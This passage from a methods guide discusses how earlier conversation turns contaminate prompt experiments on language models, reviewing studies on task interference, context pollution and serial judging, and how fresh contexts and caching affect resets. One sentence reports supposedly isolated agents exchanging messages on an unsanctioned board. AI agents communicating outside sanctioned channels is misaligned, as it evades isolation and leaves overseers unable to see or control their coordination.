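An experimenter should choose which of these differences to measure based on how people will use the prompt. The isolated effect is relevant to someone who asks a single question in a new conversation. A developer who plans to attach the sentence to every message in a long conversation needs the comparison in the last column. If induction affects both conditions, the developer would gain 40 points from the sentence but would have measured a gain of only 20 in an alternating experiment. In that case, the isolated effect is closer to the developer's actual gain than the alternating result is.

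The alternating result correctly describes a conversation in which the user includes the sentence in every other message. There, replies to messages with the sentence admit uncertainty 20 points more often than replies to messages without it. But even in that conversation, 20 points may not be the effect of adding the sentence to a message. If induction affects both conditions equally, adding the sentence to any given message raises the rate by 30 points, whatever came before. The A and B turns differ by only 20 points because the B turn before each A turn raises the A turn's rate, and B turns get no such increase.

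An experiment on a board game shows that carryover can be hard to identify from the results. Di Nocera and Tinella (2026), in *Steady State*, tested a game about time management on two university students, who played it 12 times over three weeks. In the full version, players earned energy by completing tasks and could lose it through bad planning or bad luck. In the comparison version, dice determined how much energy they received and a coin toss determined whether they accumulated stress. Both players spent longer planning in the full version. One averaged 262 seconds, against 190 in the comparison version, and the other averaged 271, against 153.

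Di Nocera and Tinella name several ways one version of the game could have affected the other. Players might have carried planning habits from the full game into the next dice-controlled session, or a dice-controlled session might have made planning seem pointless when they returned to the full game. Either would be induction, making the two versions look more alike. But returning to the full game might also have made players more alert to the consequences of their choices, which would be contrast. The researchers say they cannot distinguish these possibilities, and they do not present their comparisons as estimates of isolated effects.

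Four of the six chance-based sessions followed a full game, but only one of the six full games did. By the carryover equation, the expected difference between the versions is therefore d − c/2, where d is the isolated effect and c is the effect of having just played the full game. If playing it added 40 seconds of planning to the next session, the first player's gap of 72 seconds would understate the isolated effect by 20 seconds.

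Estimating c would require comparing sessions of the same version that followed different versions. The full game and the chance-based version each followed itself only once in the whole experiment, so each comparison would depend on a single session. Practice also makes the comparison harder, because both players planned faster in their last session of each version than in their first.

### How much interference matters

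Barlow and Hayes treat interference mainly as a question of generalization. On this view, the experiment fairly compares two treatments for a person receiving both, but it is uncertain whether the better one would work as well alone. Campbell and Stanley had similarly listed multiple-treatment interference among the threats to external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment.

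This is a reasonable view for a clinician who wants to choose a treatment. The clinician will keep only the better treatment, so the ranking matters more than the size of the difference. Under the first equation, a long alternating series ranks the treatments correctly as long as c is smaller than d. For example, carryover of 10 points would not change the decision if the effect were 30 points, and contrast would make the right choice more obvious.

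The argument is weaker for prompt experiments, where researchers often report the size of an effect and readers apply it elsewhere. A measured difference of 20 points accurately describes the alternating conversation, but it understates the sentence's effect in a fresh context by a third, and a reader who sees only the alternating data cannot correct it. In the additive case, the sentence adds 30 points on every turn, including the turns inside the experiment, so calling this a limit on generalization wrongly implies that the experiment found the sentence's effect and that the only doubt is how widely it applies.

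Hains and Baer argue in *Interaction Effects in Multielement Designs* (1989) that interactions between conditions are inevitable and often worth studying. People outside experiments rarely encounter one treatment at a time. The boy in the classroom would have had other teachers with other rules, so it may be more useful to know how he responds to being ignored after a time-out than how he would respond if he had never been given one.

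The point about usefulness applies well to language models, because users routinely give an instruction, drop it and move on to something else in the same conversation. An instruction such as "Say so if you are unsure" might still work three questions later, or it might make the model less cautious once it is gone. Experiments that use only fresh contexts can't show whether either happens.

The claim that interference is inevitable is harder to defend. An experimenter can't erase a child's history before each session, but can start every trial with a language model in a fresh context. The effect of a condition measured in isolation is also specific to one setting, because the context still contains the system prompt and the model still has its training, but the experimenter can specify that setting completely and reproduce it.

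Interactions between conditions are also a reason to avoid strict alternation. To learn how the sentence affects later turns, the experimenter needs to compare A trials that follow B trials with A trials that follow other A trials. In an ABAB series, every A trial after the first follows a B trial, so the experimenter can't make this comparison.

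## When earlier turns change a model's later answers

Earlier turns don't always change a later answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, described earlier, keeping the full history cut one model's correct answers by more than half but barely affected two others. The effect depends on the model, the task, how much earlier material there is, how closely it resembles the later question, and whether the model's own replies stay in the context window.

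Most of the evidence comes from studies of task changes, long conversations and ratings made in series, rather than from experiments that alternate two conditions. These studies can show that earlier text affects later replies, which is necessary for carryover, but they rarely show whether turns from the two conditions would affect later replies differently.

### A change of task

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models six turns of one task and then a question from another. They used five datasets: news summarization, film-review sentiment, questions about tweets, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are now old models. They supplied correct answers for the first six turns, so the models' own mistakes in those turns could not affect the final answer.

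The table gives the change in algebra accuracy relative to the same questions with no history, in per cent.

| Six earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| Summarization | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Sentiment | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
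| Tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |

Summarization turns lowered the average for every model, but these percentages make the effect look larger than it was. The algebra test has 99 questions, and the drops after summarization equal roughly three to five questions. Three of the models scored between 21% and 31% without any history, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they showed little algebra skill that earlier turns could disrupt. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives smaller drops for the switch from summarization to algebra, from zero for GPT-4 to 19% for Mistral.

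The sentiment test is larger, with about 1,070 reviews. With no earlier turns, the models classified 87% to 92% of them correctly. After six turns of another task, accuracy changed by less than 3% in all cases but one, where Llama's fell 5.3% after algebra.

Gupta and colleagues also propose a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require a correct answer. Let u be the newest message, h the history, and r* the reply the model is most likely to give to u with no history. The sensitivity is the average, over many questions and histories, of

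log [ P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of that reply without the history, and the bottom is the probability with the history. If the history halves the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. A value of zero means the history did not change the reply's probability, and a negative value means it made the reply more likely. The measure would suit the running example, where no question has a correct answer. However, it requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not calculate it for the two GPT models.

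A high value doesn't mean the answers got worse. Llama's highest value on the algebra questions, 31.5, came after earlier algebra questions, which barely changed its average accuracy. Mistral's lowest, 0.8, came after sentiment turns, which raised its accuracy by 12%. Because r* is a whole reply, rewording the same answer can also raise the value.

### Similar and dissimilar material

Gupta and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how different two tasks were and how much accuracy fell when the conversation switched from one to the other. They had four language models rank the tasks by similarity, and the small number of tasks made this a crude test.

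Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, controlled similarity much more closely. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, older models not trained to follow instructions. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then repeated the test with up to about 1,000 tokens of other text before both sentences.

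Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia made no significant difference to accuracy at any length. Sentences that tested the same point of grammar had a large effect. Accuracy rose if they were grammatical and fell far below chance if they contained the same kind of error as the test pair, which means the models reliably preferred the wrong sentence. Sentences with errors of a different kind lowered accuracy much less.

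This result is awkward for prompt experiments because their trials usually resemble each other by design. An experimenter comparing two versions of a question will ask similar questions in a similar format, which fills the context window with the kind of text that had the most influence here.

Unrelated material is not always harmless in newer models. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked six models 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, after histories of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some histories were real conversations between users and chatbots. Others were exam questions with correct answers, either in science or in subjects such as law and history. With the exam questions, the researchers gave the task instructions, including the required answer format, either only at the start of the conversation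 or again just before the test question. The results for the longest exam histories were as follows:

| Model | No history | Science history, instructions at start | Non-science history, instructions at start | Non-science history, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.0% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 34.0% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
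| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 29.3% | 20.5% | 41.6% |

Gemini Flash lost 73% of its accuracy after non-science questions and recovered most of it when the instructions were repeated. Its reduced score of 12.8% was about half what guessing would give, which suggests that a lack of knowledge didn't cause the drop. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that the drop occurred mainly because the models had stopped answering in the format the scoring program could read, even though every earlier answer in the conversation used it.

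Dissimilar material here mostly made the models stop following an early instruction, and had much less effect on their science knowledge. With the instructions repeated, science and non-science histories gave similar results. In the Sinha experiment, by contrast, the content of the earlier text influenced the models, most strongly when that text was similar.

### The amount of earlier material

Adding more history sometimes has little further effect. When the earlier material in the Hankache experiment was ordinary chat, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens of it, and was 45.8% with 64,000. Gemini Pro lost 5.7 points by 16,000 tokens and only 0.7 more by 64,000. But accuracy kept falling in some runs where the instructions appeared only at the start. After non-science questions, Gemini Flash's accuracy was 30.5% at 4,000 tokens, 18.0% at 16,000 and 12.8% at 64,000.

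Even 4,000 tokens is a long history for a prompt experiment with short questions. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested histories of 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns. Twelve models judged, yes or no, whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh context or after a history of other items with verdicts attached. The verdicts in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote the histories in advance, so the verdicts in them were not ones the model had just given.

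When the model was given a history of earlier turns, its most common verdict over ten repetitions differed from its verdict in a fresh context in 15.3% of cases. The average shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. Five skewed turns had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or scattered through it. No history had fewer than five turns, so the shift might reach its full size after just one.

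The answers shifted, but the direction is less clear. Under the paper's formula, a negative score after a mostly "no" history means that "no" became less common, but Temkit reads the negative average as a move towards "no". The count of changed verdicts is the same under either reading. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories raised the probability of "yes". The follow-up also qualifies the claim about length, since Llama's probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 to 13 points between 5 and 50 turns.

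In an alternating experiment, keeping the conversation short may not help. Temkit found the full shift at five turns, and the later trials in a ten-trial conversation are already past that point.

### The model's own replies

Supplying the answers in the conversation history keeps an experiment controlled, but in an ordinary conversation the model's own mistakes stay in the context window. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests with the models' own replies in the history, accuracy still changed after the task switched, though by different amounts.

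The best-known study of this problem is *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues. They took tasks that fit in one message, such as school mathematics problems, and revealed the details one turn at a time. Performance fell substantially in all 15 models. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) write that Laban and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models guessing at missing details and trying to solve the problem too early. Huang and colleagues reran 103 of the mathematics problems, replacing the models' earlier replies with a placeholder and leaving the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered, so the earlier replies must have caused some of the loss.

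Conversations rarely reveal a problem piece by piece, so Huang and colleagues also used 350 real conversations, each with 5 to 10 exchanges. GPT-5.2 and three open models, with about 4, 8 and 20 billion parameters, answered the users' messages with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. A fifth model, GPT-5, judged which answer was better. For three of the four models, quality held up when one-sentence summaries replaced the earlier replies, and also when only the latest exchange remained. Deleting the whole history lowered quality for all four.

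Despite this last result, a prompt experiment can leave out history if every trial is self-contained, meaning that a model can answer it from the current message alone. Users often refer back to what they or the model said, and a model that can't see the earlier turns will answer badly. But 36.4% of the user turns were self-contained, and an experimenter can write every trial that way, as in the running example.

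Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, false facts or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. In one conversation, a user had received code for one plotting method and then asked for another. The model wrote correct code without its earlier reply in the context window, but with that reply included, it carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug.

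To estimate how common pollution is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. In the most common type (39 cases), GPT-5.2 kept to the task or assumptions of an earlier reply and ignored part of the user's latest instruction. The researchers checked only some of the classifications by hand, so 14% is a rough figure.

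They then tested whether any text of the same length would have the same effect. For the 96 replies in the three most common categories, they replaced all the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or random code and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The classifier found no pollution in any of the new answers. This makes length alone an unlikely explanation for these cases, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the earlier replies left no false fact or faulty code to carry over, and the test covered only flagged replies, some of which might have been free of pollution on a second attempt even with the original history.

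### Judgements made in series

A series of ratings, in which one model judges many items in one context, is closer to the alternating experiment. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares rating each item alone, rating items one after another with earlier ratings kept in context, and rating all items in one prompt. It cautions that the last arrangement also changes the reply format, which might by itself lead a model to spread its ratings out.

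Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, mostly avoid that difficulty by comparing one batch with another. Their models judged 25 items per prompt, writing the verdicts in order. The items were social-media comments to check for harm, short student answers to grade, and reviews to rate in stars. For five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving an item to a different random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading. Any trivial edit to a prompt changes some decisions, so the researchers also reworded the instruction and renamed the item labels for comparison. A new batch changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more decisions than those edits did.

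These changes barely affected how well the verdicts agreed with human labels overall, because some items moved up and others down. In a comparison of two conditions, such changes add noise and may not bias the average. But the batches also had a systematic effect, since even a majority vote over fifteen random batches disagreed with the verdict the item received when judged alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases.

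To find out what carried the influence, Xie and Alanwar edited the text partway through a reply. Replacing the verdicts the model had already written with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing the texts of the neighbouring items changed 9% to 26%. So both the earlier questions and the earlier answers affect later decisions, and removing only one would leave some influence.

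An earlier verdict can also make the opposite verdict more likely on the next item. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals in one context, in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

About half of that gap could arise without any carryover. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after an acceptance there is one fewer acceptable proposal among the remaining 29. If every proposal always received the same verdict, this alone would lower the next acceptance rate by 1/29, or 3.4 points. Differences in strictness between batches work in the opposite direction, since a strict batch has runs of rejections. Li and Ding therefore fitted a model that separates these influences:

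log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + b · (1 if the model accepted the previous one) + adjustments for first place and for the batch

The estimate of b was negative for all three judges, so an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely, which is a form of contrast. The equation resembles the carryover equation in the previous section, except that the influence comes from the previous reply instead of the previous condition. This influence lasted for one item for Gemini, as in the carryover equation, while Claude's last three ratings all had an effect.

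An earlier verdict can affect a model's score even if the model didn't give that verdict itself. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that described the text as a revision and gave its previous score, which was drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average score in seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The note also gave the number of the attempt, so the previous score may not explain the whole drop. A human marker might likewise be stricter with a text that had already failed.

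### Harder judgements and different models

The same history affects a model's answer more when the model could easily have answered either way. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, a new batch changed 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions on star ratings, where the right answer is usually plain, compared with 11% to 22% on harm and grading. Temkit measured a model's uncertainty about an item by how much its verdicts varied in fresh contexts. The average standardized shift was about twice as large for the most uncertain items as for items that always got the same verdict. Verdicts also changed much more often for code (29%) than for comments (11%) or meals (6%).

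Xie and Alanwar explain why small influences can change so many decisions. Suppose that each reply depends on a hidden score and that the model says "yes" when the score passes a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the context, with the rest coming from the items themselves. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is at the median and D is small, two different contexts give different decisions for a proportion of about

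√(2D) / π

of the items. With D at 1%, this is 4.5%. With D at 10%, it is about 14%. A context that accounts for very little of the score can therefore change a noticeable number of yes-or-no replies. Moving the threshold away from the middle reduces the proportion, because fewer items are then close to it.

The running example scores each reply as yes or no, and the rates of 40% and 70% are not far from 50%. A question that the model always answered by admitting uncertainty would be much less exposed to carryover, but useless for measuring the effect of the added sentence.

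Larger models aren't reliably less affected by earlier turns. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in a new batch, somewhat fewer than the smaller models in the same study. But in the Hankache experiment, Claude Sonnet was more accurate than the smaller Claude Haiku when neither had a history, and much less accurate after a long non-science history. Temkit found smaller shifts in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4.1 Nano, but only slight differences between three sizes of Claude. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable models in these studies, and an experimenter using a newer model can't assume either a similar effect or none.

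### What carries the influence

An earlier turn could affect a later reply in at least four ways. The model might keep following an earlier instruction, learn a pattern from the examples in the context window, copy its earlier replies, or infer what the experimenter is comparing. These require different precautions. For example, replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder would stop it from copying them but would leave the old instruction in the context window.

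The most obvious danger in the running example is that an instruction persists too long, but this danger also has the least direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from the cases in which GPT-5.2 kept to an earlier task despite a new instruction, but there the model was following its own earlier reply, not an instruction that the user had dropped. In the Hankache experiment, models had the opposite problem and stopped following an instruction that still applied. The shortest history in that experiment was 4,000 tokens, far longer than ten short questions and answers. How well "Say so if you are unsure" would persist for one or two turns is still unknown.

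Learning from examples has much better support. In the Sinha experiment, ungrammatical sentences made the models prefer more sentences like them. The models received no instructions, gave no replies of their own and had no training in conversation, so neither a lasting instruction nor a tendency to repeat themselves can explain the result. In the Gupta experiment, six turns of summarization with supplied answers raised the models' scores on a further summary by 59% to 159%, probably because the examples showed them how short a high-scoring summary should be.

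Copying is harder to separate from learning, because a model's earlier reply is also an example it can learn from. Xie and Alanwar swapped in verdicts from another batch, which might have given the model other verdicts to repeat or taught it a different standard. Their experiment does separate the influence of earlier answers from that of earlier questions. The effect of an item's position also suggests that earlier answers matter. When the researchers reordered an item's neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in first place, where the model had not yet written any verdicts, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% at other positions.

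Simple copying also can't explain the contrast Li and Ding found, because a judge that repeated itself would accept more proposals after an acceptance. The judges might instead compare each proposal with the last one they accepted, or keep to a rough quota. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

No experiment here tests whether a model changes its answers because it has inferred the experimenter's purpose. Temkit speculates that a history of evaluations might put a model into a more critical frame. Most of the effects above don't require this kind of inference. A series of student answers in random order doesn't contain two conditions for a model to notice, and the smallest model in the Sinha experiment, with 124 million parameters, is very unlikely to have inferred its experimenters' purpose.

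### Where contamination is likely

The table applies these findings to experiments that switch conditions within one conversation. "Evidence" means a study measured something close to the situation, and "inference" means the expectation is reasoned from related results.

| Situation | Influence of earlier turns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns contain consistent examples of the behaviour being measured | Likely | Evidence: Sinha and colleagues, for small older models |
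| The model judges borderline items one after another | Likely, in either direction | Evidence: Xie and Alanwar; Li and Ding |
| The answers are clear-cut | Usually small | Evidence: star ratings in Xie and Alanwar; sentiment in Gupta and colleagues |
| Earlier turns are unrelated, and each new message repeats the full instructions | Usually small | Evidence: Hankache and colleagues, with losses of up to 15% |
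| The conversation has at least five earlier turns | Possible at full strength | Evidence: Temkit |
| The conversation has one to four earlier turns | Possible | Inference |
| One condition adds an instruction and the other merely omits it | Likely | Inference from OpenAI's *Model Spec* and from context pollution |
| Neutral turns separate the conditions, but the old instruction stays in the context window | Still possible | Inference from the lasting effect of scattered turns in Temkit |

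The running example fits several of the riskier rows because its questions are all alike, the model could plausibly answer them either way, and only one condition includes the instruction. The direction of the carryover is much harder to predict, because the grammar experiment suggests induction and the research proposals suggest contrast. Both predictions are inferences, since none of these studies used anything like the added sentence.

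## Starting each trial in a fresh context

The surest way to stop earlier turns from influencing a reply is to leave them out of the request. The experimenter's program does this by starting a new list of messages for every trial instead of adding to the old one. In the running example, the request for the third trial contains question 3 and nothing from the first two trials. The model can't keep following "Say so if you are unsure" or imitate its answer to question 2, because its input includes neither.

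A reset removes the carryover term from the earlier equation, which leaves

Y_t = m + d·z_t + error

With a reset before every trial, the expected difference between B and A is d, or 30 points, for any order of trials. In the limiting case described earlier, a shared conversation gave 15 points for the order ABAB and zero for BBAA.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to limit the length of sessions or reset the context between conditions. Resetting only when the condition changes prevents less carryover than resetting before every trial. It keeps the added sentence out of the A trials, but if ten B trials share a conversation, nine of them follow other B trials. The experiment then compares a conversation of B trials with a conversation of A trials. If induction affects both conditions, the measured difference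 can reach 40 points in the running example, even though the isolated effect is 30.

### The two designs in MacBehaviour

The MacBehaviour package by Duan and colleagues supports both arrangements, under the names "multiple-trials-per-run" and "one-trial-per-run". A run is one conversation, and the experimenter assigns trials to runs by giving each trial a run number in a spreadsheet. Duan and colleagues suggest multiple trials per run for researchers who want to copy a human experiment closely or study the effect of earlier trials. Using one trial per run removes that effect.

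The designs also differ in how they pair the conditions. In the package's example of a shared design, one conversation includes the fragment about Pelcra and another the fragment about Pelcrad, so later pairs of fragments follow different histories. With one trial per conversation, the two requests differ by a single letter. The package can also collect several independent replies to the same request, such as 20. It turns this option off in shared conversations, where each reply would start a different continuation.

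In the validation experiments described earlier, the gap between open and closed names was larger for all three models when each conversation contained only one trial, though differences in the instructions and reply limits may explain part of the increase.

### Why a reset is stronger than a washout period

In medical trials that give each patient several treatments, researchers often leave a washout period between treatments so that one can wear off before the next begins. If the body eliminates half of a drug every six hours, about 6% remains after a day. Researchers have to judge how long to wait, and no wait will undo what a patient has learned or reverse the progression of a disease. In the time-out study described earlier, a return to baseline between treatments did not prevent an order effect.

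A reset removes all of the earlier text, so both conditions can start from an identical point. The experimenter can also use the same questions in both, and so can't mistake a difference in the questions for an effect of the added sentence. In a shared conversation, the model would already have answered each question once by the time it saw that question again.

Two episodes that start from the same point may differ by the time the treatment arrives. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* gave a model the same 50 tasks in all six conditions, but the messages that distinguished the conditions came only after repeated failures. By then, random differences in the model's choices had made the episodes differ. Only 36 of the 50 tasks led to the failures that triggered a message in all five message conditions. The researchers could have compared the messages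 from an identical point by saving one failing episode for each task and continuing a copy of it under each of the six conditions.

### What alternation still protects against

With fresh contexts, alternation mainly guards against changes over calendar time, such as model updates. Lin cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed substantially differently on several benchmark tasks.

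Suppose that an update halfway through the running example raises the rate of admissions by 10 points under both conditions. The expected results depend on the order:

| Order | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A trials, then all B trials | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| All B trials, then all A trials | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| A and B alternating throughout | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

Alternation spreads the change evenly over both conditions, but it helps less if the update changes the effect itself. If the new version follows the added sentence more reliably, so that the rate under B rises from 70% to 90% while the rate under A stays at 40%, the alternating study gives a difference of 40 points. This is the average of 30 before the update and 50 after it, and is wrong for both versions. A graph of the results over time would show the data paths moving apart.

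The scoring can drift too. If a second language model scores the replies, its provider may update it, and a human scorer may become stricter with practice. A scoring model also needs a fresh context for each reply. The judges in Li and Ding's experiment were less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. A scorer with that tendency could make one trial's result depend on the previous trial, even though the tested model never received the earlier trial. Lin recommends saving the complete raw replies. The experimenter can then rescore them all with one version of the scorer, in an order that mixes the conditions.

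### What a reset can leave behind

In a forum thread titled *Possible context leakage between API calls?*, a developer reported that a model still referred to a gear icon after the developer had removed every mention of one from its instructions. Another user suggested that the developer might have been sending back an earlier reply that mentioned the icon, that a stored conversation might have supplied it, or that the model might have mentioned a gear icon even without an earlier mention in its context. No one in the thread established which explanation was right.

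An experimenter can test for the last possibility by comparing A trials run before any B trials with A trials run between B trials. In the running example, suppose there are 200 A trials in each set. If about 40% of the replies in each set admit uncertainty, there is no sign of a leak. But the margin of error on the difference between the sets is about 10 points, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

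Chat websites can leak information between trials by saving facts about a user and adding them to new conversations. Lin warns that this memory feature and custom instructions can contaminate measurements, and recommends using the API, the interface for programs, instead. Anyone who has to use a website can turn memory off, then check that it is off by asking the model to remember an invented word in one conversation and asking for the word in another. If the model supplies the word, memory is still active. Failure to supply it is weaker evidence that memory is off, because the software may save only some facts.

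A server may also hold the conversation. OpenAI's stored conversations, for example, remain available across sessions, devices and jobs. If the program reuses a conversation's identifier by mistake, the model receives the old history even if the program has started a new message list. The experimenter should check the saved requests for identifiers of conversations or previous responses, and compare the number of input tokens on the first and last trials. With fresh contexts and questions of similar length, the number should stay about the same, while a steady rise means the history is growing.

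Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, can leave material outside the conversation. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists "project context" among the material the program sends with every request. If one run changes a file that the program loads as project context, the next run may start from different text even though it has no earlier messages. The experimenter can prevent this by starting every run from a fresh copy of the same files, and can confirm that the copy is unchanged by comparing it with the original before each run. Any network connections between runs and any tools that store data need the same treatment. Separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) may not be enough. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood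 Research, two AI safety organisations, of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

Resets don't protect against unannounced model updates. Lin recommends selecting an exact model version where the provider allows it and recording the date of every trial. The experimenter can also repeat a small, fixed set of questions each day. A sudden change in the replies would suggest that the model or the service had changed.

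Replies can also vary because of how providers compute them. Providers often process several users' requests together, and the grouping, which depends on traffic, can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they calculate, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two words are almost equally likely, this difference can decide which one the model produces. Lin notes that rounding and changes in infrastructure can make replies vary even at temperature zero.

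This variation carries no text from one trial to another, so it mostly adds noise. But it could bias the comparison if all the A trials ran at a quiet hour and all the B trials at a busy one, which is another reason to alternate them. To measure the noise, the experimenter can send the same prompt many times at temperature zero and count the distinct replies.

Even a fresh context usually contains text that the experimenter didn't write. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching describes a hidden system message that comes before the developer's instructions, and says that changing the reasoning effort setting can rewrite part of it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that turning web search on or off modifies the system prompt. So if the two conditions use different settings, they may also start from different text, although this text carries nothing over from earlier trials.

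### Caches that save work and caches that repeat replies

Prompt caching reuses saved calculations across requests without influencing later replies. When two requests begin with exactly the same text, a provider can save the intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. The model still processes the rest of the request and generates a new reply. Anthropic says this reply is identical to the one the user would get without caching. For a model that chooses words at random, this can only mean that caching doesn't change the probabilities of the possible replies.

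Prompt caching can't bring in text from another trial, because the provider reuses calculations only for text that is also in the current request. The single question in the running example would be too short to cache anyway, unless it came with a long system prompt. Recent OpenAI models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and the lowest minimum for any Claude model is 512.

The cache can complicate the check on input tokens. Anthropic reports tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it and all other input tokens as separate numbers. An experimenter who looks only at the last number could miss a long history, so the check should use the sum of all three.

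Response caching is a threat because the software saves a finished reply and returns it whenever the same request comes in, so ten trials of one prompt could produce a single reply copied ten times. Lin writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services did not cache responses at the time, but that researchers' own software might. Long replies that match word for word at a high temperature suggest caching. Lin suggests turning caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Since the identifier is part of the model's input, it should have the same form in both conditions.

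### Weaker measures

Several other measures leave some of the earlier text in place. The table shows what the model would receive on the third trial of the running example, in the order A, B, A:

| Measure before trial 3 | Added sentence from trial 2 | Reply from trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait an hour | Present | Present |
| Add ten neutral turns | Present | Present |
| Keep only the latest exchange | Present | Present |
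| Replace the history with a summary | Possibly present in substance | Possibly present in substance |
| Delete the sentence from the history | Absent | Present |
| Replace the reply with a placeholder | Present | Absent |
| Ask the model to disregard earlier messages | Present | Present |
| Start a fresh context | Absent | Absent |

Waiting does not remove the added sentence, because the program resends the whole history with each request. Time matters only when software deletes something on a schedule. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, so a program that relies on one may be unable to retrieve it after that, but conversation objects have no such limit.

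Neutral turns also leave the earlier text in the context window, and in Temkit's experiment the effect of a few early turns did not noticeably weaken over many further turns. Neutral turns can themselves change the answers, as ordinary chat did for GPT-4o in the Hankache experiment.

Dropping old turns does not give each trial a fresh context, because the most recent turns remain. PsychScanner's *Memory Types*, the documentation for another package for experiments on language models, describes a setting that keeps only a chosen number of recent messages. If that number is ten, the model receives the last five questions and answers, which in an alternating schedule always include some from the other condition. Keeping only the last exchange would be worse under strict alternation, because that exchange would always come from the other condition.

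The same package can ask the model to condense the dropped messages into a summary. In the running example, an accurate summary might well include the user's wish that the model admit when it was unsure, so a more accurate summary could carry more of the earlier condition into the next trial.

Editing the history is more selective. OpenAI's newest models have a separate field for instructions that apply only to the current request. If the experimenter put the added sentence there, it would disappear before the next turn, but the reply written under it would remain, much as an old reply might have kept the gear icon in the forum developer's conversation. Replacing the reply with a placeholder would remove the reply but leave the added sentence. Removing both would leave only the old question, so a fresh context would be simpler.

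Asking the model to disregard earlier text is the least dependable of these measures, because it leaves all that text in the context and relies on the model to comply. *Knowledge After Collapse* included such a request, and one model still gave far fewer correct answers with the full history than in a fresh context. Duan and colleagues told their models at the start of each shared conversation that the fragments were unrelated, and still found smaller gaps between conditions in those conversations. They didn't run a version without that statement, so it may have helped a little.

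### A very strict reset

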